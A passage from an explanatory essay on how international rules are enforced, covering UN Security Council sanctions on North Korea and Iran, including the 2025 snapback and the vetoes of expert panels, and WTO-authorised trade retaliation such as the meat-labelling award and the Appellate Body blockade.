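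Military strikes on Iran also weakened the Agency's ability to detect violations, which is the standard its defenders want to judge it by. Until 13 June 2025, inspectors could visit Iran's main enrichment plants and measure its most dangerous material. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged those plants but left several hundred kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium, which no inspector has seen since.

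## Sanctions by the UN Security Council

In September 2026, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the only international body that can order every UN member to restrict its dealings with a country. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council impose sanctions and authorise military force.

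### The legal steps

The Council first decides under Article 39 that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, and the Council has treated nuclear tests, civil wars, coups and the financing of terrorism as threats. The Council does not have to find that a country has broken a treaty. This mattered for North Korea, which the Council first sanctioned three years after the country announced that it was leaving the NPT.

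Article 41 then lets the Council order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties. A government therefore cannot use a trade agreement with the target as grounds for refusing to apply an embargo. Members must do what the Council "decides" in a resolution, but they can usually treat what it "calls upon" them to do as a request.

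Sanctions need at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking them. Council members involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to sanctions, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting.

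### From a resolution to a frozen account

The Council usually sets up a committee of all fifteen members to run each set of sanctions. A government that wants to add a person, company or ship to the list sends the committee a name and its reasons. The committee adds the name if no member objects within a set number of days. Any member can therefore block a listing, including the ten that have no veto in the Council.

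Most governments must then make the listing binding under their own law. The European Union does this with a regulation that binds banks in all its member countries. A bank checks the new names against its customer list, freezes any matching account and tells the authorities. Customs officers also need a national law that lets them open containers and seize banned goods.

Many committees also have a panel of independent experts in subjects such as shipping, finance and weapons. The experts inspect seized goods, trace the owners of companies and report violations, but they cannot punish anyone or force anyone to answer questions.

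The case of one North Korean ship shows how these steps work in practice. In July 2013, officials in Panama searched the *Chong Chon Gang* on its way home from Cuba and found two MiG-21 fighter jets and parts of missile systems under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar. Cuba said it was sending old equipment for repair, but the expert panel concluded that the arms embargo covered repairs too. The panel also identified the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management. The committee listed the company in July 2014, which required governments to freeze its assets. The company responded by renaming most of its ships.

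### North Korea

The Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea after nearly every major weapons test from 2006 to 2017. Every resolution in the table passed unanimously, with Russia and China in favour.

| Date | What North Korea had done | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Ban on trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods, and on sales of luxury goods to North Korea; asset freezes |
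| June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all its arms exports and most arms imports; cargo inspections; an expert panel |
| January and March 2013 | Satellite launch and third nuclear test | More listings; limits on banking and cash transfers |
| March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports, with an exemption for people's livelihoods |
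| November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| August 2017 | First intercontinental missile tests | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; limits on oil imports |
| December 2017 | Longer-range missile test | Refined oil imports capped at 500,000 barrels a year; North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

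Until 2016 the sanctions on North Korea mainly covered weapons and the people who traded in them, but later measures hit the wider economy. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell by more than 90 percent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018. North Korea publishes no trade figures, so the estimate relies on what its trading partners report and misses smuggling. Most of the lost exports had gone to China, which accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade.

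There is good evidence that North Korea's government wanted relief from sanctions. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle plants at the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United States agreed to lift the economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Donald Trump refused because he wanted more in return.

But the weapons programme kept growing. North Korea resumed missile tests in 2019 and intercontinental missile tests in 2022. By 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 nuclear warheads. The country's response to Covid-19 suggests how much economic damage its leaders would accept. They closed the borders in January 2020, and by 2021 total trade had fallen to about a quarter of its 2018 level. A government willing to do this is unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons to regain some exports. Sanctions may still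 have made the programme slower and more expensive, but nobody outside the country can say by how much.

Enforcement against North Korea weakened when Russia became a buyer of its arms. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after more North Korean missile tests. The UN's expert panel later investigated reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, which would violate an embargo Russia had voted for. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and China abstained. Russian diplomats said the panel had become a Western tool and wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions. Britain's ambassador has said this veto ended 14 years of UN expert monitoring (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

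The sanctions themselves stayed in force, because the Council would need a new resolution to lift them. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and that Russia had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined oil, over twice the annual limit. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

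No veto can stop the new team from publishing. But its members are all American allies or close partners, while the UN panel included experts from Russia and China, which made its findings harder to dismiss as partisan. The new team also has no UN committee to act on its reports, so the eleven countries have to use their own sanctions or persuade other countries to act.

### Iran and the snapback rule

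In July 2006, five months after the IAEA first reported Iran to the Council, the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and that December the Council banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile goods to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies involved in its nuclear and missile programmes. The Council banned Iranian arms exports in 2007 and added travel bans and cargo inspections in 2008. In June 2010 it banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran, prohibited Iran from working on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and created an expert panel. Iran kept enriching uranium, and increased its centrifuges from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

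The UN never banned Iran's oil exports. The United States and the European Union targeted them with their own sanctions in 2012, and the exports roughly halved. Thomas Biersteker, who helped lead the largest study of UN sanctions, points out that UN resolutions often ask states to "exercise vigilance", which many states take as encouragement to go further than the UN has. In *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, Biersteker (2015) also notes that the promise of relief is widely credited with helping the nuclear talks of 2013 and 2014. UN sanctions probably contributed to the 2015 deal, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the broader American and European measures.

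Under the deal, Iran would limit its nuclear programme and the Council would lift its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones. The negotiators therefore wrote snapback into Resolution 2231, the Council resolution that endorsed the deal. It works in four steps:

1. A country that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council does not vote on whether the complaint is true.
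2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution passes, the sanctions stay lifted. It needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution.
4. If it does not pass within the 30 days, all the old sanctions return.

Permanent members of the Security Council can normally use their veto to block sanctions. Under the snapback procedure for Iran, sanctions return after a complaint unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. France, which could not impose sanctions alone under the ordinary rules, could therefore restore them by making a complaint and vetoing the resolution, even if the other fourteen members wanted Iran's relief to continue.

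The rule does not settle who may start the process. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback, although the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected or declined to support the attempt, most arguing that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants in the Iran nuclear deal when they triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, and UN officials restored the old list of sanctioned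 people and companies, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*.

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the Europeans skipped steps in the deal's dispute process and had broken their own commitments under the deal. Russia also argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

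The argument about expiry is weak on its own, because Resolution 2231 would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned, and by 18 October they had been back for three weeks. Russia therefore has to show that the snapback was invalid from the start. Its complaint about the dispute process is more serious, but the resolution required only that a participant notify the Council and that 30 days pass without the Council adopting a resolution to continue the relief.

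### The restored sanctions in 2026

On paper, the sanctions again freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict missile development. The European Union and Britain have put them back into their own laws, but Russia and China, the countries most able to supply Iran with weapons, refuse to apply them.

The UN bodies that enforce the sanctions hardly function. The National reports that Council members have not agreed on who should chair their committees in 2026, so the Iran committee has no chair and cannot do any work. In April, UN officials proposed eight experts for the committee's panel, and diplomats say Russia and China rejected them all. The panel had formally existed since the snapback, but Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) explains that it never had any members.

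On 17 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American representative said Russia and China feared that the panel would expose their dealings with Iran. Britain said the sanctions still bound every UN member. France said it would look for other ways to enforce them, and one possibility is a group of states like the one that monitors North Korea.

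Snapback protects the return of sanctions from a veto, but not the committee and expert panel that oversee them. A single Council member can still delay the appointment of a chair or an expert, and a permanent member can veto the panel's renewal. Without a panel, no independent UN body collects evidence on whether countries apply the restored sanctions, so it is hard to tell how many do.

The Council next discussed Iran on 27 October. Russia and China voted against the agenda but could not block the meeting because the vote was procedural. The meeting went ahead after a vote of 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi told members that he still could not verify Iran's uranium stock. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that he had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed plants and that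 he suggested reviving the Cairo agreement.

By then, seven weeks after the referral, the Council had imposed no new obligation on Iran. In 2006, by contrast, Russia and China voted for sanctions within a year of the first referral.

### How often UN sanctions work

The most detailed evidence on UN sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials that Biersteker helped lead. The group studied 23 sets of sanctions that the Council imposed after 1991. Some had lasted for decades and changed a great deal, so the group divided the 23 sets into 63 episodes. In its codebook (Targeted Sanctions Consortium, 2019), a new episode starts when the type, target or purpose of the sanctions changes, or when enforcement changes significantly.

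The group distinguished three purposes. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it by making the banned activity harder and more expensive. Or they can signal that it has broken an international norm. The researchers worked out the purposes of each episode from the Council's resolutions and the design of the sanctions. For each purpose, they then judged how far the Council had got what it wanted and how much the sanctions had contributed. An episode had to do well on both to count as effective. Biersteker gives these results:

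| Purpose | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Only five episodes count as successful coercion. In one, sanctions helped persuade Eritrea to stop arming the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, and in another they helped persuade rebels in Sierra Leone to let UN peacekeepers into their territory. Sanctions did better at constraining terrorists. After September 2001, they almost stopped al-Qaeda from moving money through ordinary banks, although its leaders did not change their goals.

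Sanctions against nuclear programmes had the worst results. The researchers rated none of the seven Iranian and North Korean episodes as effective for any purpose, though they rated all seven as mixed at signalling and three as mixed at constraining. The quantitative database dates from 2013, before the toughest sanctions on North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran. The Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* lists an update for 2025–26.

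The percentages depend on judgement, because the Council almost never uses sanctions alone. Diplomacy accompanied UN sanctions in 97 percent of episodes, sanctions by countries or regional bodies did in most, and military force did in 55 percent. In Sierra Leone, for example, a rebel leader lost his diamond income and then signed a ceasefire while under attack from British troops, so nobody can measure exactly how much the sanctions contributed.

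A count of imposed sanctions also leaves out threats that worked. Suppose the Council threatens 100 governments, and 40 give in. It sanctions the other 60, and 6 of them later change course. The success rate for imposed sanctions is 10 percent, but the policy worked in 46 of the 100 cases. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, say threats are more effective than sanctions. They cite reports that the threat of sanctions helped persuade President Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen to leave office in 2012.

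The true success rate may still not be much higher than 10 percent, because the count leaves out some failed threats as well as successful ones. For example, a government may ignore a threat because it expects a friendly veto, and the Council may then do nothing. These omissions bias the figure in both directions, and nobody has a complete list of threats with which to correct it.

The Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, has a broader database of nearly 200 cases, including sanctions by single countries, and counts about one in three as a success. That figure may be too high. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, largely because military force or other causes explained the rest.

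In the same database, Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that nearly half of sanctions succeed when trade between the countries is worth more than 10 percent of the target's economy. About 40 percent of successes come in the first year, before the target has found new suppliers and customers. Democracies give in more often than authoritarian governments, which can make their domestic opponents bear the losses. By these measures, sanctions on North Korea had poor odds because it is a dictatorship, had years to adapt, and traded very little with the Western governments that most wanted it to disarm.

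### Great powers and their allies

The most common criticism of the system is that permanent members can protect themselves and their friends. The Council imposed no sanctions on the United States and Britain for invading Iraq in 2003, or on Russia for invading Ukraine. Russia and China blocked sanctions on Syria's government during its civil war, and the United States has used its veto many times to protect Israel. In the earlier condition for deterrence, d × r × L > G, a reliable veto brings *r*, the chance of a Council response, close to zero, however good the evidence is.

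Defenders of the veto reply that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it, and that ordering sanctions against one of them could split the organisation or lead to war. They have a point, since the Council cannot make Russia or the United States obey, but this does not justify a veto over an expert panel that only collects evidence.

Reforms so far have made vetoes more embarrassing but have not limited their use. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of each veto. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocities. More than 100 countries support the idea, but Russia, China and the United States do not. The General Assembly can recommend sanctions when the Council is deadlocked, but countries don't have to follow its recommendations.

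### Evasion and harm to civilians

Sanctions make smuggling profitable. North Korean tankers switch off their tracking signals and take on oil from other ships at sea. Biersteker found that corruption and crime increased in 69 percent of UN sanctions episodes, and that authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54 percent, partly because rulers can reserve scarce goods for their supporters. Evasion also costs the target money, so sanctions can still constrain it, as their defenders usually argue. They constrain it less when a permanent member breaks the embargo, because a buyer such as Russia can pay well and has little to fear from the Council.

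The harm to civilians was worst in Iraq. The Council banned nearly all trade with the country after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and much of the embargo lasted until 2003. Later studies contradicted the survey behind a famous claim that the embargo had killed half a million children, but it certainly left many Iraqis poorer, hungrier and sicker. The Council changed its approach as a result. It last imposed a new total embargo in 1994, on Haiti, and has since used measures such as asset freezes, travel bans and bans on particular goods. *UN Targeted Sanctions* (United Nations University, 2017) describes these measures as designed to affect only those relevant to the policy problem.

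Targeted sanctions can still harm bystanders. Biersteker found humanitarian damage in 39 percent of episodes. The 2017 bans on North Korean textiles and seafood put workers out of a job, and aid groups had trouble finding banks that would transfer their money. In December 2022 the Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions. The exemption lets a charity pay a port fee to a listed company, but it does not help a textile worker whose factory can no longer export.

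### The rights of people on the list

Governments can put a person on a UN sanctions list without a trial. In October 2001 the committee dealing with al-Qaeda listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. He had no hearing and could not see the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the freeze violated his rights, even though it carried out a UN decision.

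The ruling left European governments with conflicting duties to the Council and to their own court. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or one of them takes the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012.

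The ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People on the Iranian and North Korean lists must send their requests to a UN office, which passes them to the relevant committee and the governments involved. The committee for the Iranian list currently has no chair and cannot do any work.

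## Trade retaliation authorised by the World Trade Organization

The WTO can authorise trade penalties against any of its 166 members, including those with a veto in the UN Security Council, and until December 2019 a losing government could not block them. The usual penalty is authorised retaliation, which lets the winner of a case restrict its trade with the loser up to a set value, normally by raising tariffs.

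### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty that governs these cases, a dispute starts with consultations. If talks do not settle it within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally three trade experts who are not citizens of either country. The panel takes written and oral arguments, shows both sides a draft and issues a report. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seats for seven judges and assigns three to each case.

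A report takes legal effect once the Dispute Settlement Body, where every member has a seat, adopts it. This body normally decides by consensus, so a single objection stops a decision. The WTO's founders reversed that rule for the main steps of a dispute: creating a panel, adopting its report or an appeal ruling, and authorising retaliation. Under this "reverse consensus", a decision passes unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Winners do not reject rulings in their own favour, so approval is automatic in practice. Under the WTO's predecessor, members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to respond to American limits on dairy imports. The Netherlands never used that permission.

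A defendant can still delay a panel by one meeting. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a dispute over two new American tariffs, of 25 and 12.5 percent, on Brazilian goods. The United States objected to the panel on 24 November 2026, but Brazil will get one if it asks again.

After WTO members adopt a ruling, the losing member has 30 days to tell them what it plans to do. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period" to do so. The two sides agree on the length or an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. The loser then typically changes its law and announces that it has complied. If the winner disagrees, it can ask for a compliance panel, made up of the original panelists where possible. If the new law also breaks the rules, the winner can ask to retaliate. The loser can challenge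 the proposed amount of retaliation before arbitrators under Article 22.6, and their decision is final.

The deadlines conflict because members must approve retaliation within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, but a compliance panel alone takes 90. Governments therefore sign "sequencing agreements" in which the winner waits for the compliance ruling before requesting retaliation, and the loser promises not to object that the request is late. The European Union and Indonesia had concluded such an agreement over palm oil by June 2026, according to WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. The agreement suspended an arbitration already under way on Indonesia's request for sanctions.

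If everyone kept to the timetable, a fully contested case would take about three years: two months of consultations, a year for the panel and appeal, 15 months to comply, and about eight months for the compliance panel, a second appeal and the arbitration. Canada and Mexico's case against American meat labels took seven years.

### The meat-labelling award

From 2008, American rules required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meatpackers had to track Canadian and Mexican animals separately, which made it cheaper to buy only American ones. Canada complained in December 2008, and Mexico brought a similar case. In June 2012 the Appellate Body agreed that the rules treated imported livestock less favourably, but it overturned a finding that the labels failed in their aim of informing shoppers, according to the Congressional Research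 Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods*. The United States made the labelling rules stricter in 2013. A compliance panel rejected the new rules too, and the Appellate Body agreed in May 2015. The next month, Canada and Mexico asked the WTO for permission to retaliate.

Under Article 22.4, the retaliation must be "equivalent" to the benefits that the winner has lost. The arbitrators therefore had to estimate counterfactual exports, meaning what Canada and Mexico would have sold if the United States had followed the rules. They used this formula:

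annual limit = (P₁ × Q₁) − (P₂ × Q₂)

P₁ and Q₁ are the price and quantity of exports without the unlawful rule, and P₂ and Q₂ are the actual price and quantity. Suppose Canada would have sold a million cattle a year at $1,000 each without the rule, but sold 800,000 at $900. Its lost revenue is $1 billion minus $720 million, so it may retaliate against $280 million of trade a year.

P₂ and Q₂ come from trade records, but nobody observed P₁ or Q₁. The labels coincided with the 2008 recession, when trade in almost everything collapsed, and the Canadian dollar had recently risen. Extending past trends gives different answers depending on the years chosen. The trend in total cattle imports from 1989 to 2008 predicts about 2.2 million animals from both countries in 2015. The trend from 2004 to 2008 predicts 4.5 million from Canada alone, twice as many as it had ever sent. That trend is steep because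 Canadian exports were recovering from an American ban over mad cow disease. For Mexico, the trend over the same years predicts that exports would have fallen to zero by 2014.

Canada claimed $1.6 billion a year in lost exports and Mexico claimed $515 million, while the United States estimated Canada's losses at $43 million and Mexico's at $48 million. Canada and Mexico also wanted to count the lower prices their ranchers received at home. The arbitrators refused, which was reasonable, since meatpackers and shoppers in those countries gained from the same low prices.

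On 7 December 2015 the arbitrators set the limits at C$1,054.729 million a year for Canada, as JD Supra's *WTO COOL Decision* reports, and about US$228 million for Mexico. The total, just over US$1 billion, was probably too high. Before the labels, the United States had never imported more than $2.5 billion of cattle and pigs from the two countries in a year. In 2014, with the labels in force, it imported $2.9 billion. The award implies that it would have imported $3.9 billion without them, more than 50% above the previous record. High cattle prices that year may justify some of that increase, but hardly all of it.

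Canada planned a 100 percent surtax on American goods up to the authorised value. Its list included mattresses, wooden furniture, cherries, ketchup and stoves, which gave industries with no interest in meat labels a reason to lobby against the labels. On the day of the award, two Canadian ministers threatened to retaliate unless the US Senate took "immediate action", according to AJOT's *Canada, Mexico win $1 billion sanctions against US. in meat spat*. The House of Representatives had already voted for repeal in June. AASV's *Congress Repeals ‘COOL’ Meat Labeling Provision* (2015) reports that the main American pork lobby then sent Congress a letter signed by 248 other organisations.

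Congress put the repeal into a spending bill, and President Barack Obama signed it on 18 December, eleven days after the award. USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack* (2015) ended enforcement the same day. The WTO authorised the retaliation on 21 December, when it was no longer needed. Canada and Mexico kept the right to retaliate in reserve until they could see that their livestock was moving freely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* (2016).

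In *Congress Repeals Country of Origin Labeling Requirements*, Tidgren describes the repeal as a response to the ruling, and the dates support her. But the labels already had powerful opponents in Washington. American meatpackers had disliked them from the start because they wanted the imported animals, and Congress had once delayed the labels for years by denying them funds. A foreign tariff threat is less likely to succeed when no domestic industry wants the law repealed.

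### What happened after other awards

The meat-labelling dispute was only the twelfth in twenty years to produce an arbitration award on retaliation. The table covers some of the best-known cases.

| Measure, and year of award | Who could retaliate | Annual limit | Did they? | Did the law change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU import rules for bananas (1999) | United States | $191 million | Yes, until 2001 | Yes, in stages, with a final settlement in 2009 |
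| EU import rules for bananas (2000) | Ecuador | $202 million | No | As above |
| EU ban on hormone-treated beef (1999) | United States | $117 million | Yes, for over a decade | No, but the EU opened a quota for hormone-free beef |
| US tax breaks for foreign sales corporations (2002) | European Union | $4.04 billion | Yes, from March 2004 | Yes, Congress repealed them in October 2004 |
| US ban on online gambling from abroad (2007) | Antigua and Barbuda | $21 million | No | No |
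| US cotton subsidies (2009) | Brazil | Varied; about $830 million in 2010 | No | Partly, in 2014 |
| US meat labels (2015) | Canada and Mexico | C$1.05 billion and $228 million | No | Yes, before retaliation began |
| European aid to Airbus (2019) | United States | $7.5 billion | Yes, until a truce in 2021 | Partly, through new loan terms |
| US aid to Boeing (2020) | European Union | $4 billion | Yes, until the same truce | Partly, as Washington State ended a tax break |

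The foreign sales corporation award was so large because it concerned an export subsidy, which WTO rules prohibit outright. Arbitrators can allow "appropriate" measures against prohibited subsidies, and they let the EU retaliate up to the full value of the subsidy, regardless of how much its own companies had lost. The EU began with a tariff of 5 percent and added a percentage point each month, which gave Congress a reason to act quickly and European importers time to find other suppliers. Congress could also replace the tax breaks with other, larger ones in the same bill, which made repeal easier.

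In the beef dispute, the EU put up with the American tariffs because many European voters opposed hormones in meat, and $117 million a year was small for an economy of its size. In the aircraft cases, each side held an award allowing it to impose tariffs on the other. The two sets of tariffs covered cheese, wine, tractors and many other goods. In 2021 the governments agreed to suspend them for five years, but they did not settle the dispute over subsidies.

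### How often governments comply

The table leaves out the many disputes in which a government lost and simply changed its rules. In a 2005 study of the system's first decade, William Davey, a former head of the WTO's legal division, found that governments had implemented about 83 percent of the rulings against them, though often late. Bruce Wilson, who later held the same job, reviewed the record up to early 2007 and found that governments had promised to comply in virtually every case and had already complied in most.

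Both counted formal compliance, meaning that a government changed the offending measure. It may then put up a different barrier. In 2016, Stephen Chaudoin, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc examined import data on the disputed products from roughly the WTO's first fifteen years and found no general rise in the defendant's imports after a dispute. But Michael Bechtel and Thomas Sattler found in 2015 that the winner's exports to the loser grew substantially in the three years after a ruling. They measured trade across a whole sector, where more can change for reasons unrelated to the case, so the product-level result is the better test of whether the disputed barrier came down.

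The complainant's leverage also affects the outcome of a dispute. In a 2004 study of disputes from 1973 to 1998, the economist Chad Bown found that defendants opened their markets further when the complainant bought a larger share of their exports. The domestic procedure for changing the law affects compliance too. Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton (2014) found that the United States complied faster and more reliably when the president's officials could act alone than when Congress had to vote.

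All these figures cover disputes from before the appeal system broke down in 2019, so they do not measure the WTO's current compliance rate.

### Who bears the cost

A country that wins a dispute gets nothing for harm already done. Retaliation can begin only after the reasonable period for compliance has ended, and it must stop when the unlawful measure does. In Perishable News' *Canadian Meat Associations Welcome WTO Arbitration Ruling On COOL* (2015), Canadian meat producers complained of seven years of "staggering" losses. At the annual rate the arbitrators set, seven years would come to about C$7.4 billion, and the United States paid none of it. In 2000, however, a panel told Australia to recover the full amount of an illegal subsidy from a leather company. Other members objected strongly, and later panels have not done the same.

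The loss *L* in the earlier condition for deterrence, d × r × L > G, is therefore zero for the first few years of a breach. After that it matches the victim's continuing losses, which may be far less than the violator gains. A government that needs to protect an industry only until the next election can break the rules without penalty.

Retaliation also hurts the country that imposes it, because a Canadian tariff on American stoves makes stoves more expensive for Canadians. Large economies limit the damage by picking goods they can easily buy elsewhere. Ecuador could not do this in the banana case, since much of what it bought from Europe was machinery that its own companies needed. Under WTO rules, a country that wins a dispute should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred, but if that is impractical it can retaliate in another sector, or even under a different WTO agreement.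 The arbitrators therefore let Ecuador suspend its protection of European intellectual property.

Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won the same right against the United States, whose laws shut out its online gambling industry. The United States defended its restrictions as protecting public morals, but could not show that it applied the same standard to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Antigua then claimed $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators awarded $21 million a year because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to foreigners. In January 2013, the WTO authorised Antigua to ignore American copyrights and patents up to that value. Antigua has never done so, and the American restrictions remain. Antigua depends heavily on American tourists and investors, so its government has good reason to avoid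 a dispute over copyright.

Brazil did better with a similar threat in the cotton case. In 2010 it published a list of American goods and prepared to suspend patents as well. The United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while it worked on its farm law. Brazil is a much larger market for American drugs and software than Antigua. Mexico proposed letting small countries that win cases sell their retaliation rights to bigger countries, and African members asked for collective retaliation, but the WTO adopted neither idea.

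### A price for breaking the rules, or a way to end the breach?

Some scholars regard these limits as deliberate. Judith Bello, an American trade lawyer, argued in the 1990s that a losing government is free to choose between changing its law, offering compensation and accepting retaliation. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes made an economic version of this argument in 2002, treating retaliation as a price. If a labelling law is worth $300 million a year to the United States and costs Canada $200 million, both could be better off if the United States kept the law and compensated Canada. A penalty equal to the harm permits this, while one above $300 million would push the United States to drop the law even though it is worth more to the United States than it costs Canada.

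Under the treaty text, a losing country does not seem free to accept the consequences instead of complying. Article 22.1 describes retaliation as temporary and adds that it is not "preferred to full implementation". The case also stays on the agenda until the loser complies. In 2000 the EU won a case about an American law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying the composers. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years and did not change the law. It was still filing status reports on the case in June 2026, which suggests that the payment had not settled the matter.

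But the equivalence standard fits the idea of a price, and arbitrators have had to apply both parts of the text. Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that arbitrators treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of retaliation, but give more weight to restoring the balance of trade benefits when they set its level.

The economic argument also has a weakness, because retaliation is a poor way to compensate anyone. A Canadian tariff on American ketchup gives nothing to the rancher who lost sales, and it costs Canadian shoppers money. The payments to Brazil's cotton growers came closer to a true price, but the WTO cannot order such payments because compensation is voluntary. On the legal question, critics of the "price" view have the better case, since a losing government is obliged to comply. In practice, though, a rich government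 that dislikes a ruling enough can often treat the penalty as a fee for not complying.

### How losing governments regained a veto

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and later administrations have done the same. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) describes how the terms of two of the last three judges ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear a case.

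Under a second rule, Article 16.4, members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending indefinitely if there are no judges to decide it. Without adoption there is no legal duty to comply, no deadline and no right to retaliate. Any government that loses before a panel can now block the case by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers call it.

By September 2026 governments had appealed panel reports to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body 25 times, four of them in the previous year, according to a WTO official in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States did so early in 2026, after a panel reported on 30 January on China's complaint about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and energy law. Members took the report off their agenda once the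 United States appealed. China was disappointed, while the United States said that the panel had ignored China's dominance of renewable energy industries (WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)). The EU and Indonesia also both appealed a report on stainless steel in November 2025.

The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members never agreed to. At a meeting in October 2026, US officials listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Many of the older complaints concern rulings that restricted how Washington calculates duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. The United States also objected, correctly, that judges took longer than the 90 days the rules allow. Other governments shared some of the wider concerns and offered in 2019 to restate the limits on the judges' powers, but Washington considered this inadequate.

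The US blockade of appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body is harder to defend than the US complaint about how the body worked. The treaty requires members to fill vacancies "as they arise", which leaves little room for keeping every seat empty until other members agree to reforms. The blockade has also freed the United States, a frequent defendant, from having to accept any ruling it dislikes. The United States replies that it makes no sense to restart the body before its problems are fixed.

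### Working around the gap

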